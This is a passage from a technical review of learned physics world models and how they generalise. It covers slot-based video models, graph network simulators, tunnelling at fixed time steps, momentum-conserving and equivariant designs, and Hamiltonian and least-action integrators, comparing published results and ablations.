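Slot-JEPA did best on both, but its score fell by 34 points. Each figure comes from 50 cases, so 58 per cent is 29 successes. V-JEPA 2.1, which uses image patches rather than slots, reached 54 per cent when it also received the goal position as numbers. That is two fewer successes, which is too small a difference to show that either model is better.

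Nazirjonov and colleagues found a similar pattern with a wider set of changes to Push-T. When they recoloured the objects, their slot model kept the highest success rates. The success rate of DINO-WM, which uses similar pretrained features but no slots, fell only moderately, while that of LeWM, trained from scratch with one vector per frame, collapsed. The researchers suggest that most of the robustness comes from the pretrained features and not from the slots. Every model had difficulty when the background colour changed, and all of them failed when an object's shape changed.

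In most of these tests, the closest thing to new physics is a new shape. The laws of contact and friction are the same for a square and a T, but a push at one end turns a T and may move a square quite differently. A model that had learned those laws and could identify the shape from the image could predict the difference. These models seem instead to have learned how a T responds to a pusher, which is enough when only the T's colour changes.

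None of the slot models was tested with a deliberate change in gravity, mass or friction. The evidence for Causal-JEPA comes from familiar kinds of scene, apart from a few example predictions in PHYRE. The evidence for Slot-JEPA comes from new layouts, new shapes and new visual settings, including a simulated robot arm. After training on recordings of real robots, Slot-JEPA completed 93 of 108 tasks with the simulated arm, compared with 38 for V-JEPA 2.1. The simulation looked very different from the recordings, but the tasks were ordinary reaching, picking, rotating and placing.

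Resani and Shi did change mass and friction, in a simulated task where a robot finger pushes a block. Training on pairs of futures reduced the error in the predicted effect of a push by about 20 per cent, compared with a model trained on the same data without the comparison, but raised the error in predicting the actual next state by about half. Most of that increase disappeared when they added the new objective to an already trained model, and the error in the predicted effect still fell by about 13 per cent. The tests that changed mass and friction also removed or reversed a misleading visual cue from training, so part of the improvement may come from ignoring that cue. The model in these tests represented the whole scene as a single vector, so the results can't show whether representing objects separately would have helped.

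## Graph models that predict from positions and velocities

Graph models receive objects' positions, velocities and often masses as numbers, so they don't have to find the objects first and poor vision can't explain their failures. This makes it easier to test whether representing a scene as separate objects helps a model predict motion in new physical situations. The models' errors come from the learned functions, the rule for linking objects, the size of the time step, or the build-up of small errors over a rollout.

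### More objects than in training

The main claim of the early papers on graph models was that the models could transfer to new scenes. *A Compositional Object-Based Approach to Learning Physical Dynamics* (2016) describes a model that predicts each object's next state from its pairwise interactions with selected neighbours, so that what it learns can apply to scenes with more or fewer objects. *Graph networks as learnable physics engines for inference and control* (2018) applies a similar design to jointed bodies, with body parts as nodes and joints as edges. The paper compares this approach to an ordinary physics engine, which can simulate an unlimited number of scenes because all bodies follow the same rules.

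Battaglia and colleagues tested the claim. They trained interaction networks on six bodies attracting each other by gravity, six balls in a box, or a string of 15 masses joined by springs with one end pinned. They then tested the networks on different numbers of objects without further training. The table gives the squared error of the predicted next velocity.

| Test scene | Guessing constant velocity | Network trained on that size | Network transferred from training size |
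|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bodies | 45 | 0.21 | 0.052 |
| 12 bodies | 166 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 balls | 0.054 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| 9 balls | 0.084 | 0.0019 | 0.004 |
| String of 5 masses | 0.0080 | 0.0030 | 0.00052 |
| String of 30 masses | 0.010 | 0.00066 | 0.00074 |

The network's error on 12 bodies was about 30 times its error of 0.25 on six. Most of that increase is because the larger scene is harder to predict, since a network trained on 12 bodies did only somewhat better. On the smaller gravity and string scenes, the transferred network beat the one trained on that size, perhaps because training on a larger scene gave it more interactions to learn from. Leaving both ends of the string free or pinning both made little difference.

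Going from six balls to nine raises the number of ordered pairs from 30 to 72, but the pairwise function f_R still gets distances, masses and relative speeds like those in training. The object function f_O does get unfamiliar inputs, because it receives a sum of more effects. This is fairly harmless for gravity, since acceleration is proportional to the total force and a ReLU network tends to extrapolate linearly. Battaglia and colleagues also found that penalising large effects during training improved transfer to new numbers of objects.

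Crowding can still bring some pairs closer together than any pair in the training data. Suppose a network has learned a force of 1/r² from pairs no closer than a distance of 1. If it extrapolates linearly from there to a distance of 0.5, it predicts a force of 2, while the true force is 4. A scene with more bodies in the same space has more of these close encounters.

Raising the speed is usually a harder change. If a ball moves at 6 after training on speeds from 1 to 4, f_O receives an unfamiliar velocity at every step, and f_R does too whenever the relative velocity is also out of range, so the model has no familiar pairs to recombine. Battaglia and colleagues drew the initial speeds of their test balls from the same range as in training, so their results are strong evidence about object counts but don't show how the model handles higher speeds.

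### Relative positions and absolute velocities

Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues built one version of their simulator that received each particle's coordinates and another that used only relative positions, as the interaction network does. Moving a pile of sand ten metres to the right gives the first version new inputs, which may not have appeared in its training data.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *EqCollide*, measured what relative coordinates contribute in a simulator of soft objects that fall and collide. They replaced the relative coordinates with sums of positions, which change when the scene moves. The squared error after 25 steps rose from 31 to 77 millionths. Making the change in only one part of the model raised the error more, to 172 or 448 millionths depending on the part, so the experiment may partly measure how badly mismatched parts work together.

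The two best-known designs both give the network absolute velocities. The interaction network's f_O receives the object's own velocity, and in the simulator of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues each particle carries its last five velocities. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues mention that relative velocities could make the model unaffected by a uniform motion of the whole scene. Without relative velocities, sand in a box on a steadily moving train is a new case for the network, although the sand behaves as it would in a box at rest.

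The choice of output also affects how a network behaves outside its training range. For a ball rolling at a constant speed of 6, with a time step of 0.01, a network that predicts position must output the old position plus 0.06. One that predicts velocity must output 6, and one that predicts acceleration must output 0, which is the right answer at every constant speed. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues chose acceleration. They point out that the training objective is equivalent to one on position, because a fixed Euler step links the two. So the choice changes the function the network has to represent more than it changes the training objective. Kumar and Vantassel (2022), in *GNS*, use a similar inductive bias to make constant gravity easier to learn.

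Predicting acceleration helps less when objects collide. A ball that reverses its velocity v within one step of length δ has an average acceleration of 2v/δ. With δ = 0.01 and training speeds up to 4, the largest acceleration in training is 800. At speed 6 the network should output 1,200. If its output levels off at 800, the ball leaves the wall at speed 2 rather than 6. This could happen because Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues use layer normalisation in every internal network except the last.

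*Learning the dynamics of a one-dimensional plasma model with graph neural networks* (2023) describes a related problem in a simulation of charged sheets moving along a line. The simulator estimates velocities from changes in position. If a sheet moves forward and bounces back within one step, its estimated velocity drops sharply, and the input loses information about its momentum. Networks trained to predict collisions had to be much larger, and were still much less accurate, than networks trained on sheets that pass through each other. For identical sheets, the two descriptions differ only in how the sheets are labelled, because equal masses swap velocities when they collide head-on.

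### Links within a fixed radius

Because the number of pairs grows so quickly, Battaglia and colleagues suggested skipping interactions with negligible effects. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues do this with the linking radius in their simulator. They reported that a simulator trained on thousands of particles worked with at least ten times as many, over thousands of steps.

This kind of transfer is easier than one might expect from the particle counts, because in a larger tank of the same water each particle still has about the same number of neighbours at about the same distances. The model predicts a particle's next acceleration from this local region, which the training data cover well, and doesn't use the total number of particles.

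*When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) studies processes that spread over networks, such as epidemics, rather than moving objects. It separates the effect of a network's total size from the effect of each node's neighbourhood. Models trained on networks of 64 nodes ran on networks of 8,192. For all five kinds of process, the error grew as the test networks became more uneven, with some nodes having far more neighbours than others, though it grew only moderately for the epidemic model. A physical counterpart might be a material compressed much more tightly than in training.

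The radius can also cause a model to miss a collision. Simulators of solid objects often represent a surface as a mesh, a set of corner points joined into flat faces. If two large faces meet far from any corner, no two corners are within the radius, so the model has no link between the objects that it could use to stop them. *Learning rigid dynamics with face interaction graph networks* (2022) links faces instead of corners, which catches these collisions with a small radius. *Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision* (2024) uses the distance from each surface point to the other objects. For 100 objects of 1,000 points each, this requires at most about 10 million links, while linking all pairs of points could require 10 billion.

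*Learning Particle Dynamics Subject to Rigid Body Manipulations Using Graph Neural Networks* reports that the 2020 design did much worse with new container shapes than with familiar ones. The researchers trained several models on 1,200 simulations of about 1,000 liquid particles in a moving jug, with a cup and a floor. Their own model links each particle to the closest point on a container's surface, while the older models link it to mesh corners. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true particle clouds.

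| Test | Closest-point model | 2020 graph simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the training jug | 0.086 | 0.099 |
| Unseen beaker and wine cup | 0.091 | 0.156 |
| Unseen bottle with a narrow neck | 0.077 | 2.02 |

The two models performed similarly on the familiar jug. With the bottle, liquid leaked through the neck in the older model, although the researchers had given that model two to five times as many mesh points and had chosen a radius partly to suit it. The same law governed the liquid in all three tests, but a description of the surface that was adequate for a simple jug was too coarse for a narrow neck.

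The closest-point model also handled stirring, scooping and two jugs pouring at once, none of which were in its training data. It failed on a spinning drum, where the liquid should turn with the wall. The researchers explain that the distance from particle to wall never changes as the drum spins, so the model doesn't detect the sliding motion. That may be only part of the reason, because the model does receive the drum's recent orientations. The jugs in its training data mostly poured, slid or spilled, which may have taught it little about how a wall drags liquid along.

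### Tunnelling

Graph models advance in fixed time steps and compute the links between objects only at each step, so a fast object can jump past another between steps. Simulation researchers call this *tunnelling*.

Suppose the linking radius R is 0.1, the time step δ is 0.01, and a small ball flies straight at a thin wall. For the network to turn the ball back in time, at least one recorded position in front of the wall must lie within 0.1 of it. The ball covers 0.01v per step, so this is guaranteed only if

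vδ ≤ R, or v ≤ R/δ = 0.1/0.01 = 10

Above that speed, the outcome depends on where the steps happen to fall. If the ball's starting point is random, the chances are:

| Speed | Distance per step | No link before crossing | No link at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 33% | 0% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 60% | 20% |

At speed 15, for example, the ball might be 0.14 in front of the wall at one step, too far for a link, and 0.01 past it at the next. A link then forms, but the nearest point on the wall is now behind the ball. In training, this arrangement occurred with balls that had always been on the far side, so the network may push the ball further away. For two moving objects, v is the speed at which they approach each other.

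Staying within the limit is necessary but not sufficient for a correct prediction. When training speeds go up to 4, a ball at speed 8 always forms a link in time, but the network must still produce a larger acceleration than it did in training. At higher speeds, tunnelling adds a second cause of failure, which more training at low speeds can't remove.

The liquid study used a time step of 1/60 of a second and a radius of 0.19 between particles and objects, which gives a speed limit of about 11 length units per second. The researchers used the jug and cup from their training data but spun the jug much faster, and particles went through its wall at the start of the simulation. They attribute the failure to missed collisions. However, their evidence is a video without a speed or an error figure, so it doesn't show whether the jug exceeded the limit or the network responded too weakly to an unfamiliar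 speed.

Ordinary simulators deal with tunnelling by splitting a step into smaller ones or calculating the exact moment of contact. The researchers say it isn't clear how to add either to a learned graph simulator. One obstacle is that the network has learned to predict the average acceleration over a step of a particular length, from past velocities measured over steps of the same length. Halving the step after training changes both the inputs and the correct outputs.

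Retraining with a shorter step raises the speed limit, but a rollout then needs more steps, and the accelerations at collisions grow as 1/δ. In the plasma study, a step ten times longer narrowed the range of accelerations to learn, whereas preventing tunnelling requires a shorter step. A larger radius also raises the speed limit, but in three dimensions doubling the radius gives each particle about eight times as many neighbours. The small radius that makes face-based links efficient lowers the speed limit unless the step is also short.

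A model needs information from before the step as well as after it. *Constraint-based graph network simulator* (2021) analyses an earlier kind of simulator that moves every object and then corrects positions that break a learned rule. The rule doesn't take an object's earlier position or velocity into account. If a ball has passed through a thin wall during the step, its new position breaks no rule, so it keeps going. If it ends up inside a thick wall, the correction moves it back to the surface, where it stays instead of bouncing.

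Battaglia and colleagues' tests were far from this problem. Their time step was a millisecond and their balls started at no more than about 7 metres per second, so a ball moved about 7 millimetres per step at that speed. The smallest ball had a radius of 100 millimetres, and the network linked every pair of balls at any distance. All of this was also true of the tests with more balls.

### Three and four soft objects

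Adding objects is harder when the objects can change shape. Chen and colleagues trained *EqCollide* on 1,000 simulations in which two soft two-dimensional shapes fall and collide. The model represents each scene by a small set of control points and passes information between objects only when their surface or interior points come within 0.05 of each other. The error after 25 steps was 31 millionths with this exchange between objects and 358 millionths without it. In shorter training runs, a collision threshold of 0.03 gave about twice the error of 0.05.

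Chen and colleagues then tested the model on three objects without further training. It predicted that all three would deform on contact, but its predictions looked less accurate than with two objects. They show this result only in pictures. They report errors for three objects after another 300 training passes through 200 three-object simulations, and for four objects after fine-tuning on a small set of four-object collisions.

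| Objects | Error after 5 steps | After 15 steps | After 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original training) | 1.27 | 7.78 | 31.0 |
| 3 (after fine-tuning) | 1.30 | 11.2 | 34.1 |
| 4 (after fine-tuning) | 2.10 | 23.0 | 109.9 |

These figures, in millionths, show that a model can adapt to three objects with little additional training. They don't measure how well it extrapolates, because fine-tuning adds three-object scenes to its training data. The scenes may also differ in difficulty. MeshGraphNets, a graph simulator that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, had an error of 1,230 on new pairings of two familiar objects and 627 on three objects after the same fine-tuning.

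The contrast with the interaction network probably comes from the objects. A hard ball between two others keeps its shape, and the two pushes add up. A soft object squeezed from both sides takes on shapes that never occur in a two-object collision, so its state, as well as the number of contacts, falls outside the training range.

### Soils the simulator never saw

*Learning to Simulate Unseen Physical Systems with Graph Neural Networks* reports that existing learned simulators fail on substances absent from training, such as liquids with a different viscosity. To address this, it gives the network the material's parameters as inputs, so that a user can change them.

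Choi, Macedo and Liu (2025), in *Differentiable graph neural network simulator for forward and inverse modeling*, tested a version of this idea on collapsing slopes. They described each soil by its friction angle, which measures how strongly the grains resist sliding, and its cohesion, which measures how well the grains stick together. They first trained the network on 2,000 simulations with friction angles from 10 to 40 degrees and no cohesion. They then continued training it on 1,000 simulations with friction angles from 3 to 35 degrees and cohesion from 10 to 60 kilopascals.

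The tests covered 75 collapses of soil columns onto a flat surface, combining three column shapes with 25 sets of soil parameters. These included friction angles of 0 and 45 degrees and a cohesion of 70 kilopascals. In 39 cases, at least one parameter was outside every range used in training. Compared with a conventional simulator, the average error in runout, the distance the soil spread beyond its original base, was 7.3 per cent for the short columns, 3.6 per cent for the medium ones and 6.7 per cent for the tall ones.

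That is reasonable extrapolation, though the new parameters were only modestly outside the old ranges. Runout is also an easy measure to do well on, since a model can predict the pile's final edge fairly accurately despite earlier errors. The simulator also did well on a slope with four layers after training on at most three, with runout errors of 1.6 and 1.0 per cent on the two sides.

The largest error came from a column of soil with a friction angle of 11.25 degrees and a cohesion of 10 kilopascals, both within the training ranges. The column was 200 metres high, while the training columns were at most 100 metres, and much of the soil fell almost freely before it spread.

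Choi and colleagues examined this case particle by particle. Early in the collapse, the fastest particles were at the front of the flow and had fairly small velocity errors, even for many with speeds outside the core of the training data. The largest errors were in the particles falling almost straight down. Later, the errors were concentrated near the base, where velocities change quickly. Particles with velocities further from the training average had larger errors only near the end.

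High speed therefore caused large errors in this simulator only when the motion was also of a kind that was rare in the training data. A model that predicts acceleration only has to output the same constant for every particle in free fall, but this network also receives past velocities and the positions of neighbours, and nothing in its design requires it to ignore them. The first round of training included simulations of soil blocks thrown through the air at up to 15 metres per second in each direction. Choi and colleagues left those simulations out of the second round, so the network may have lost some of what it had learned about falling.

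## Building conservation laws and symmetry into the model

Choi and colleagues' soil simulator had to learn free fall from examples, although gravity accelerates every particle equally. Designers can instead write facts like this into a model's equations, so that every function the model can learn obeys them.

Building a conservation law or symmetry into a model can rule out wrong functions that fit the data. For the rolling ball, the rules "keep v" and "clip v" agree on the training speeds but predict 6 and 4 for a ball at speed 6. If the model has to conserve momentum and the ball hits nothing, its speed can't change, so training can't produce "clip v". Conservation of energy also rules out a drop from 6 to 4, though it would let the ball reverse direction and move at −6. Requiring the model to treat every place on the track alike makes no difference, because "clip v" already does that.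 To help, a constraint has to concern the condition that changes, which here is the speed.

A conservation law can narrow the possible outcomes of a collision without determining which one occurs. In the earlier collision, a ball of mass 1 moving at 3 meets a ball of mass 4 moving at −1. Under momentum conservation, the second ball gains whatever momentum the first one loses, so the network only has to predict the size of the push. The correct value is 6.4, which gives final velocities of −3.4 and 0.6. A network that has only seen gentler collisions might predict 4, which gives −1 and 0. The total momentum is still −1, but the kinetic energy has fallen from 6.5 to 0.5. If the model also had to conserve kinetic energy, only two outcomes would remain: the correct one, and one in which the balls pass through each other.

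### Symmetry under shifts and rotations

A model is *equivariant* under an operation if applying the operation to its input does the same to its output. For a shift g and a rotation R, this means

f(Rx + g) = R f(x) + g

where x holds the current positions and f(x) the predicted ones. A model that is right about one arrangement is then right about every shifted or rotated copy, including copies absent from the training data. A model that is wrong about it is wrong about all of them.

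Relative coordinates take care of shifts. For rotations, a common design is the E(n)-equivariant graph network, which moves each particle along the lines that join it to its neighbours:

x_i′ = x_i + sum over j of (x_i − x_j) φ(|x_i − x_j|²)

Here φ is a small network that outputs a single number. If the scene turns by 90 degrees, the lines turn with it and the distances stay the same, so the predicted movement turns by 90 degrees too.

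Orozco, Kusnur and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Equivariant Neural-Augmented Object Dynamics from Few Interactions*, used such a network to predict how ropes, cloth, a stuffed sloth and a T-shaped block respond to a robot's push. The push needs care, because its coordinates in the room would spoil the symmetry. For each particle, the model therefore computes

a_i = R(−θ)(x_i − e)

where e is the point at which the push ends and θ is its direction. If someone turns the rope and the push together, these numbers don't change.

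The researchers needed only 100 interactions per object, about five minutes of video, and 20 were enough for the block. They attribute this to the symmetry. But the network's prediction is only a target for a spring-mass simulator, which pulls its own particles towards it while keeping them connected and above the table. Without the simulator, the block's error rose from 1.3 to 4.1 after one action and from 5.7 to 23.2 after four. None of their comparisons removes only the symmetry. The closest one changes how the network receives the push, and it made planning worse.

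Orozco and colleagues acknowledge that gravity breaks rotational symmetry. Suppose a fully rotation-symmetric model receives only positions, and the scene is a single ball in mid-air. The scene looks the same after any rotation about the ball, so the predicted movement must too. The model therefore has to predict that the ball stays still, and can't learn that it falls. Designers can get round this by requiring symmetry only under rotations about the vertical, or by giving the model the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene.

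Shifting or rotating a scene cannot turn a ball moving at speed 4 into one moving at speed 6, so these symmetries do not directly help with speeds outside the training range, where the video models failed.

### Equal and opposite pushes

The interaction network computes ball A's effect on ball B separately from B's effect on A, and nothing in the model forces the two to be equal and opposite. If two balls at rest receive pushes of 1.00 and −0.97, the pair gains 0.03 units of momentum even though no outside force acted on it, and it may gain more at the next step.

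Wang, Numerow and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Conserving Graph Neural Networks for Deformable Objects*, removed this possibility from a simulator of cloth and soft solids, which they call MomentumGNN. They started from MeshGraphNets, which outputs an acceleration for every corner point of a mesh. MomentumGNN instead outputs a number w for every edge and turns it into two pushes:

Δp_i = w (x_i − x_j) / |x_i − x_j|

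Δp_j = −Δp_i

The pushes add up to zero, so they can't change the total momentum, whatever w is. They can't make the object spin either, because their combined twist is (x_i − x_j) × Δp_i, which is zero since the two vectors are parallel.

Pushes along the edges of a flat sheet can't move it out of its plane, so for cloth the network outputs a second number per edge, which changes the angle between the two triangles that share the edge. One time step then runs as follows:

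1. The program moves every point using its current velocity and the external forces, such as gravity.
2. Each network layer predicts the edge pushes and moves the points, so the next layer works with edges that point in new directions.
3. The program computes velocities from the change in position, then makes the smallest correction that restores the correct total momentum and angular momentum.

The forces between the object's parts cancel, so only external forces can change its total momentum. A sheet in free fall therefore accelerates correctly before the network contributes anything.

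Wang and colleagues first compared MeshGraphNets and MomentumGNN on a hanging cloth with some of its points pinned in place, and both did about equally well. When they removed the pins, the cloth drifted sideways in MeshGraphNets and fell straight down in MomentumGNN. This comparison wasn't quite fair, because MeshGraphNets had trained on its own published data, while MomentumGNN had trained on both pinned and free sheets. The researchers therefore retrained MeshGraphNets on MomentumGNN's data, with random rotations added, and dropped a cloth onto a ring. The cloth drifted again and didn't drape over the ring. Adding only the velocity correction from step 3 reduced the drift but made the cloth buckle.

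MomentumGNN also transferred to an unfamiliar shape. After training only on boxes, it simulated a model armadillo released at rest from a bent pose, with no external forces. The armadillo's momentum stayed at zero, as it should, while in the MeshGraphNets simulation its momentum grew quickly and it rotated out of the scene.

These comparisons are pictures, videos and momentum curves, so they are strong evidence about drift and weaker evidence about the exact shapes. The training loss also contains the material's elastic energy, so the network learned to solve equations that the researchers already knew, which is easier than finding the law in recordings. Equal and opposite pushes conserve momentum but can still add energy, as when two balls at rest push each other apart.

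The best-known evidence that such structure can help recover a law comes from a graph network trained on the solar system. In *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used about 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. They built in symmetry under shifts and rotations, along with Newton's second and third laws. The network still had to learn how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. Symbolic regression on the learned force returned Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also inferred the masses. The transformer of Vafa and colleagues had none of this structure and did not yield the law. The two studies also differed in data and architecture, so the contrast doesn't measure what each assumption contributes.

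### Hamiltonian updates

A system's *Hamiltonian* H is usually its total energy, written as a function of position q and momentum p. Hamilton's equations give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

As the system moves, H changes at the rate

(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

"Hamiltonian Neural Networks" (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) describes a network that outputs one number, H, whose derivatives give the equations of motion. The exact solution of those equations conserves the network's H, whatever the network's parameters.

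The Hamiltonian H that a network learns need not be the true energy. A network trained on pendulum swings of up to 10 degrees might learn ½p² + ½θ², when the true energy, in suitable units, is ½p² + 1 − cos θ. It would conserve the learned energy perfectly and still predict the wrong period for a 90-degree swing.

Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SlotPi*, brought the idea to slot models. One attention layer compares each slot with its own past and outputs a "momentum" P, another compares the current slots with each other and outputs a "position" Q, and a third turns P and Q into a positive number H for the whole scene. The update is

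Q̂(t+1) = Q(t) + Δt ∂H/∂P

P̂(t+1) = P(t) − Δt ∂H/∂Q

S(t+1) = λQ̂(t+1) + A(t+1)

where S(t+1) holds the next slots, λ is normally 1, and A is the output of an ordinary attention module. The researchers added A because real objects lose energy to friction, which the Hamiltonian part can't represent.

The sum is unconstrained because A is. The model doesn't use the new momentum P̂ to compute the next slots, and at the following step it computes P again from those slots. The names P, Q and H reflect the form of the calculation, and no term in the loss ties them to measured momentum, position or energy.

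The Euler step wouldn't conserve energy even without A. Take an oscillator with H = ½(p² + ω²q²) and ω = 1. One step gives q + Δt p and p − Δt q, so

q(t+1)² + p(t+1)² = (1 + Δt²)(q(t)² + p(t)²)

With Δt = 0.1, the energy grows by 1 per cent at every step. After 100 steps, which is about one and a half swings, it is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its initial value. A smaller Δt slows the growth but does not stop it. With Δt = 0.01, the energy still rises by about 10 per cent over the same time.

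Updating p first, then using the new p to update q, largely solves the problem for this oscillator. The quantity q² + p² − Δt qp then stays exactly constant, and if the oscillator starts at rest with Δt = 0.1, the energy stays within about 5 per cent of its starting value. This method works directly when H splits into a part that depends only on p and a part that depends only on q. SlotPi computes H using attention over both, so its H does not split this way.

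The arithmetic shows that SlotPi's accuracy can't come from exact energy conservation. Its predicted objects don't necessarily speed up, though, since the attention module can compensate and training on rollouts penalises visible drift.

SlotPi's gains on the slot benchmarks are mostly small. On OBJ3D, its LPIPS error was 0.0766, compared with 0.0770 for STATM, a similar slot model without the Hamiltonian part, and 0.0800 for SlotFormer. On CLEVRER, its score for how well the predicted object outlines match the true ones was 66.1, compared with 64.6 for STATM and 63.1 for SlotFormer. The largest gain among the object scenes was on real videos of things floating on water, where SlotPi scored 77.0 on the same measure and STATM scored 72.9.

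Wan and colleagues did not deliberately change the speed range, the masses or the strength of gravity between training and test in any of these main comparisons. They also list the need to retrain the model for each dataset as a limitation. SlotPi is therefore evidence that adding a module structured like Hamilton's equations can somewhat improve in-distribution predictions, but not yet that the module helps with unseen physics. Even the in-distribution comparison would be more convincing with a control that replaced the module with an unconstrained one of the same size.

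### Least-action integrators

Another approach starts from the *Lagrangian*, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy V. The *action* of a path is the Lagrangian summed over time along the path. According to the principle of least action, if an object's actual path is changed slightly while its endpoints stay fixed, the action doesn't change to first order.

A program can apply the principle directly to a list of positions q(0), q(1), q(2) and so on, h apart in time. For each step, it takes the velocity as the change in position divided by h and evaluates V at the midpoint. Requiring that a small shift in q(k) leave the total unchanged gives, for an object of constant mass M,

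M (q(k+1) − 2q(k) + q(k−1)) / h² = −½(V′ at the midpoint before q(k) + V′ at the midpoint after q(k))

This is Newton's second law in discrete steps, with the force averaged over two midpoints. If V is flat, it reduces to q(k+1) = 2q(k) − q(k−1), which keeps v constant at every speed. For the oscillator above, the exact solution conserves energy, so the growth by a factor of 2.7 disappears. However, q(k+1) appears on both sides, through the second midpoint, so the program has to solve an equation at every step.

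*LaWM* (Xiao and Ghaffari, 2026) presents a video model built around this equation. A frozen image network and a tracker follow one object through six frames and record its position, orientation, size and length. A small network compresses that history into a code of 32 numbers, which sets the mass and the potential for the clip. The program then computes each new state by starting from a constant-velocity guess and correcting it four times.

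To allow for friction, the model adds a force

F = −c v − μ tanh(v/ε)

to the right-hand side. The first term grows with speed, like drag in a liquid, and the second is nearly constant, like dry sliding. The coefficients c and μ can't be negative, so this force can only take energy out. They also stay fixed throughout a clip, which prevents the network from using friction as a general correction at each step.

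### How much of LaWM's result comes from its tracker

Xiao and Ghaffari trained a single model on 819 real clips of twelve kinds of motion, including sliding, falling, swinging and circling. They measured its error in predicting the path over ten frames, scaled by the spread of positions in the training data. In one test, they excluded uniform, decelerated and circular motion from training. In others, the pendulum lengths or launch speeds lay outside the training range.

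| Test | Best rival system | Plain network with LaWM's tracker | LaWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 0.615 | 0.355 | 0.368 |
| Unseen kinds of motion | 0.773 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Unseen pendulum lengths | 0.839 | 0.392 | 0.386 |
| Unseen launch speeds | 0.758 | 0.478 | 0.438 |

The gap between LaWM and the best rival systems looks like a large gain from physics. But those rivals located the object with a cruder method, which was off by 61 pixels on average, compared with 19 for LaWM's tracker. The third column removes this difference. It belongs to a small network that predicts

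q(k+1) = 2q(k) − q(k−1) + f(q(k), q(k−1))

This network predicts constant-velocity motion plus a learned correction, with no energy or friction law. Better coordinates alone cut its error on unseen pendulum lengths from 0.899 to 0.392. The error with the least-action equations is only 0.006 lower.

The same conclusion holds for familiar conditions when every model receives hand-annotated or otherwise reliable positions. LaWM's error was 0.201, compared with 0.203 for the plain network and 0.207 for a transformer. For launch speed, LaWM beat the plain network by 0.04, but another unconstrained model came within 0.004 of LaWM.

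The effect of the physical structure is clearer in long rollouts. The models trained on 16-frame clips and then ran to frame 64 using the same tracked coordinates. At frame 32, LaWM's error was 0.507, compared with 0.594 for the plain network and 0.655 for the transformer. At frame 64, the errors were 0.612, 0.662 and 0.720, respectively.

The learned quantities also correlate with measurements the model never received. Across 47 ramps, the learned acceleration had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the sine of the slope. Across 48 pendulums, the learned squared frequency had a correlation of 0.54 with gravity divided by length. The absolute values were wrong, so LaWM can distinguish a steep ramp from a shallow one but cannot measure the slope of either.

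### Friction and contact

Most everyday motion loses energy, so a model that conserves it exactly will be wrong about a sliding box. In LaWM's experiments, a version that kept the least-action equation but dropped both friction and the per-clip code had an error of 0.491 on damped swings. Adding friction alone reduced the error to 0.391. Removing friction from the full model more than doubled its error over 42 frames of damped swings, from 0.247 to 0.573.

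The strictest version, with neither friction nor the code, had the lowest error of all on unseen kinds of motion, at 0.375 against 0.436 for the full model. But at frame 64 of the long rollouts, it had the highest error of the ablated versions, at 2.154. This makes sense if friction and the code make the model more flexible, which lets it follow a swing as it dies down but can also cause errors on unfamiliar motion.

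Conserving momentum doesn't tell a model when contact happens or how strong it is. When a ball bounces off a wall, its momentum reverses, and the wall and the Earth take up the difference. A model that conserves the ball's momentum alone would send it through the wall. The designer has to include the wall as an object or treat its push as an external force, as MomentumGNN does with contact. Either way, the model or a separate component still has to detect the contact and get its strength right. LaWM follows one object at a time, so it can't represent a collision between two.

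Conservation of momentum is safer to build into a model than conservation of mechanical energy. Friction between two blocks turns kinetic energy into heat, but it pushes the blocks equally in opposite directions, so their total momentum doesn't change.

### Acceleration or energy conservation?

Unlike a plain predictor, a Hamiltonian or Lagrangian model conserves energy and predicts acceleration, from which velocity and position are calculated. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. They traced the models' better generalisation mainly to modelling acceleration directly and to avoiding needless complexity from the choice of coordinates. Models with the energy constraint relaxed did as well or better on systems that conserve energy, and much better on systems that don't.

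This fits the rolling ball example, where a network can correctly predict the ball's acceleration at every speed without representing energy. It also fits LaWM's comparisons, where the plain network that corrects a constant-velocity guess nearly matched the full least-action model.

Limited evidence suggests that energy-based structure helps beyond predicting acceleration. With a tenth of the training data and the same coordinates, LaWM's error was 0.504 and the plain network's was 0.656, though a transformer reached 0.515. The strict conservative version also led the plain network by 0.064 on unseen kinds of motion, a much larger margin than the full LaWM's, but that margin did not hold up across tests. On present evidence, therefore, predicting acceleration from accurate coordinates delivers most of the benefit, and energy-based structure adds something mainly when data are scarce or rollouts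 are long.

### Hand-written kinematics against learned motion

If most of the benefit comes from simple arithmetic on velocities, a designer might write the whole rule by hand. *Intercepting the Future* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a robot arm that has to grasp or stop moving objects. Its system, AHEAD, measures how fast each part of the image moves and how quickly that speed changes. A learned model then predicts the robot's camera features a few steps ahead, and the robot acts on the prediction.

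The system needs a velocity for each future step of the rollout. The researchers compared several ways of supplying it on four simulated tasks in which objects speed up or slow down. The numbers are success rates in per cent.

| Velocity during the rollout | Conveyor | Beam | Pole push | Ball on a slope | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 50.6 | 87.2 | 58.4 | 90.6 | 71.7 |
| Fully learned | 76.8 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 56.8 | 78.7 |
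| Constant acceleration | 88.4 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 |

On the rolling ball task, the fully learned version succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the constant-velocity rule 91 per cent, but the learned version beat constant velocity on the other three tasks. The constant-acceleration rule was the best on average and did well on all four.

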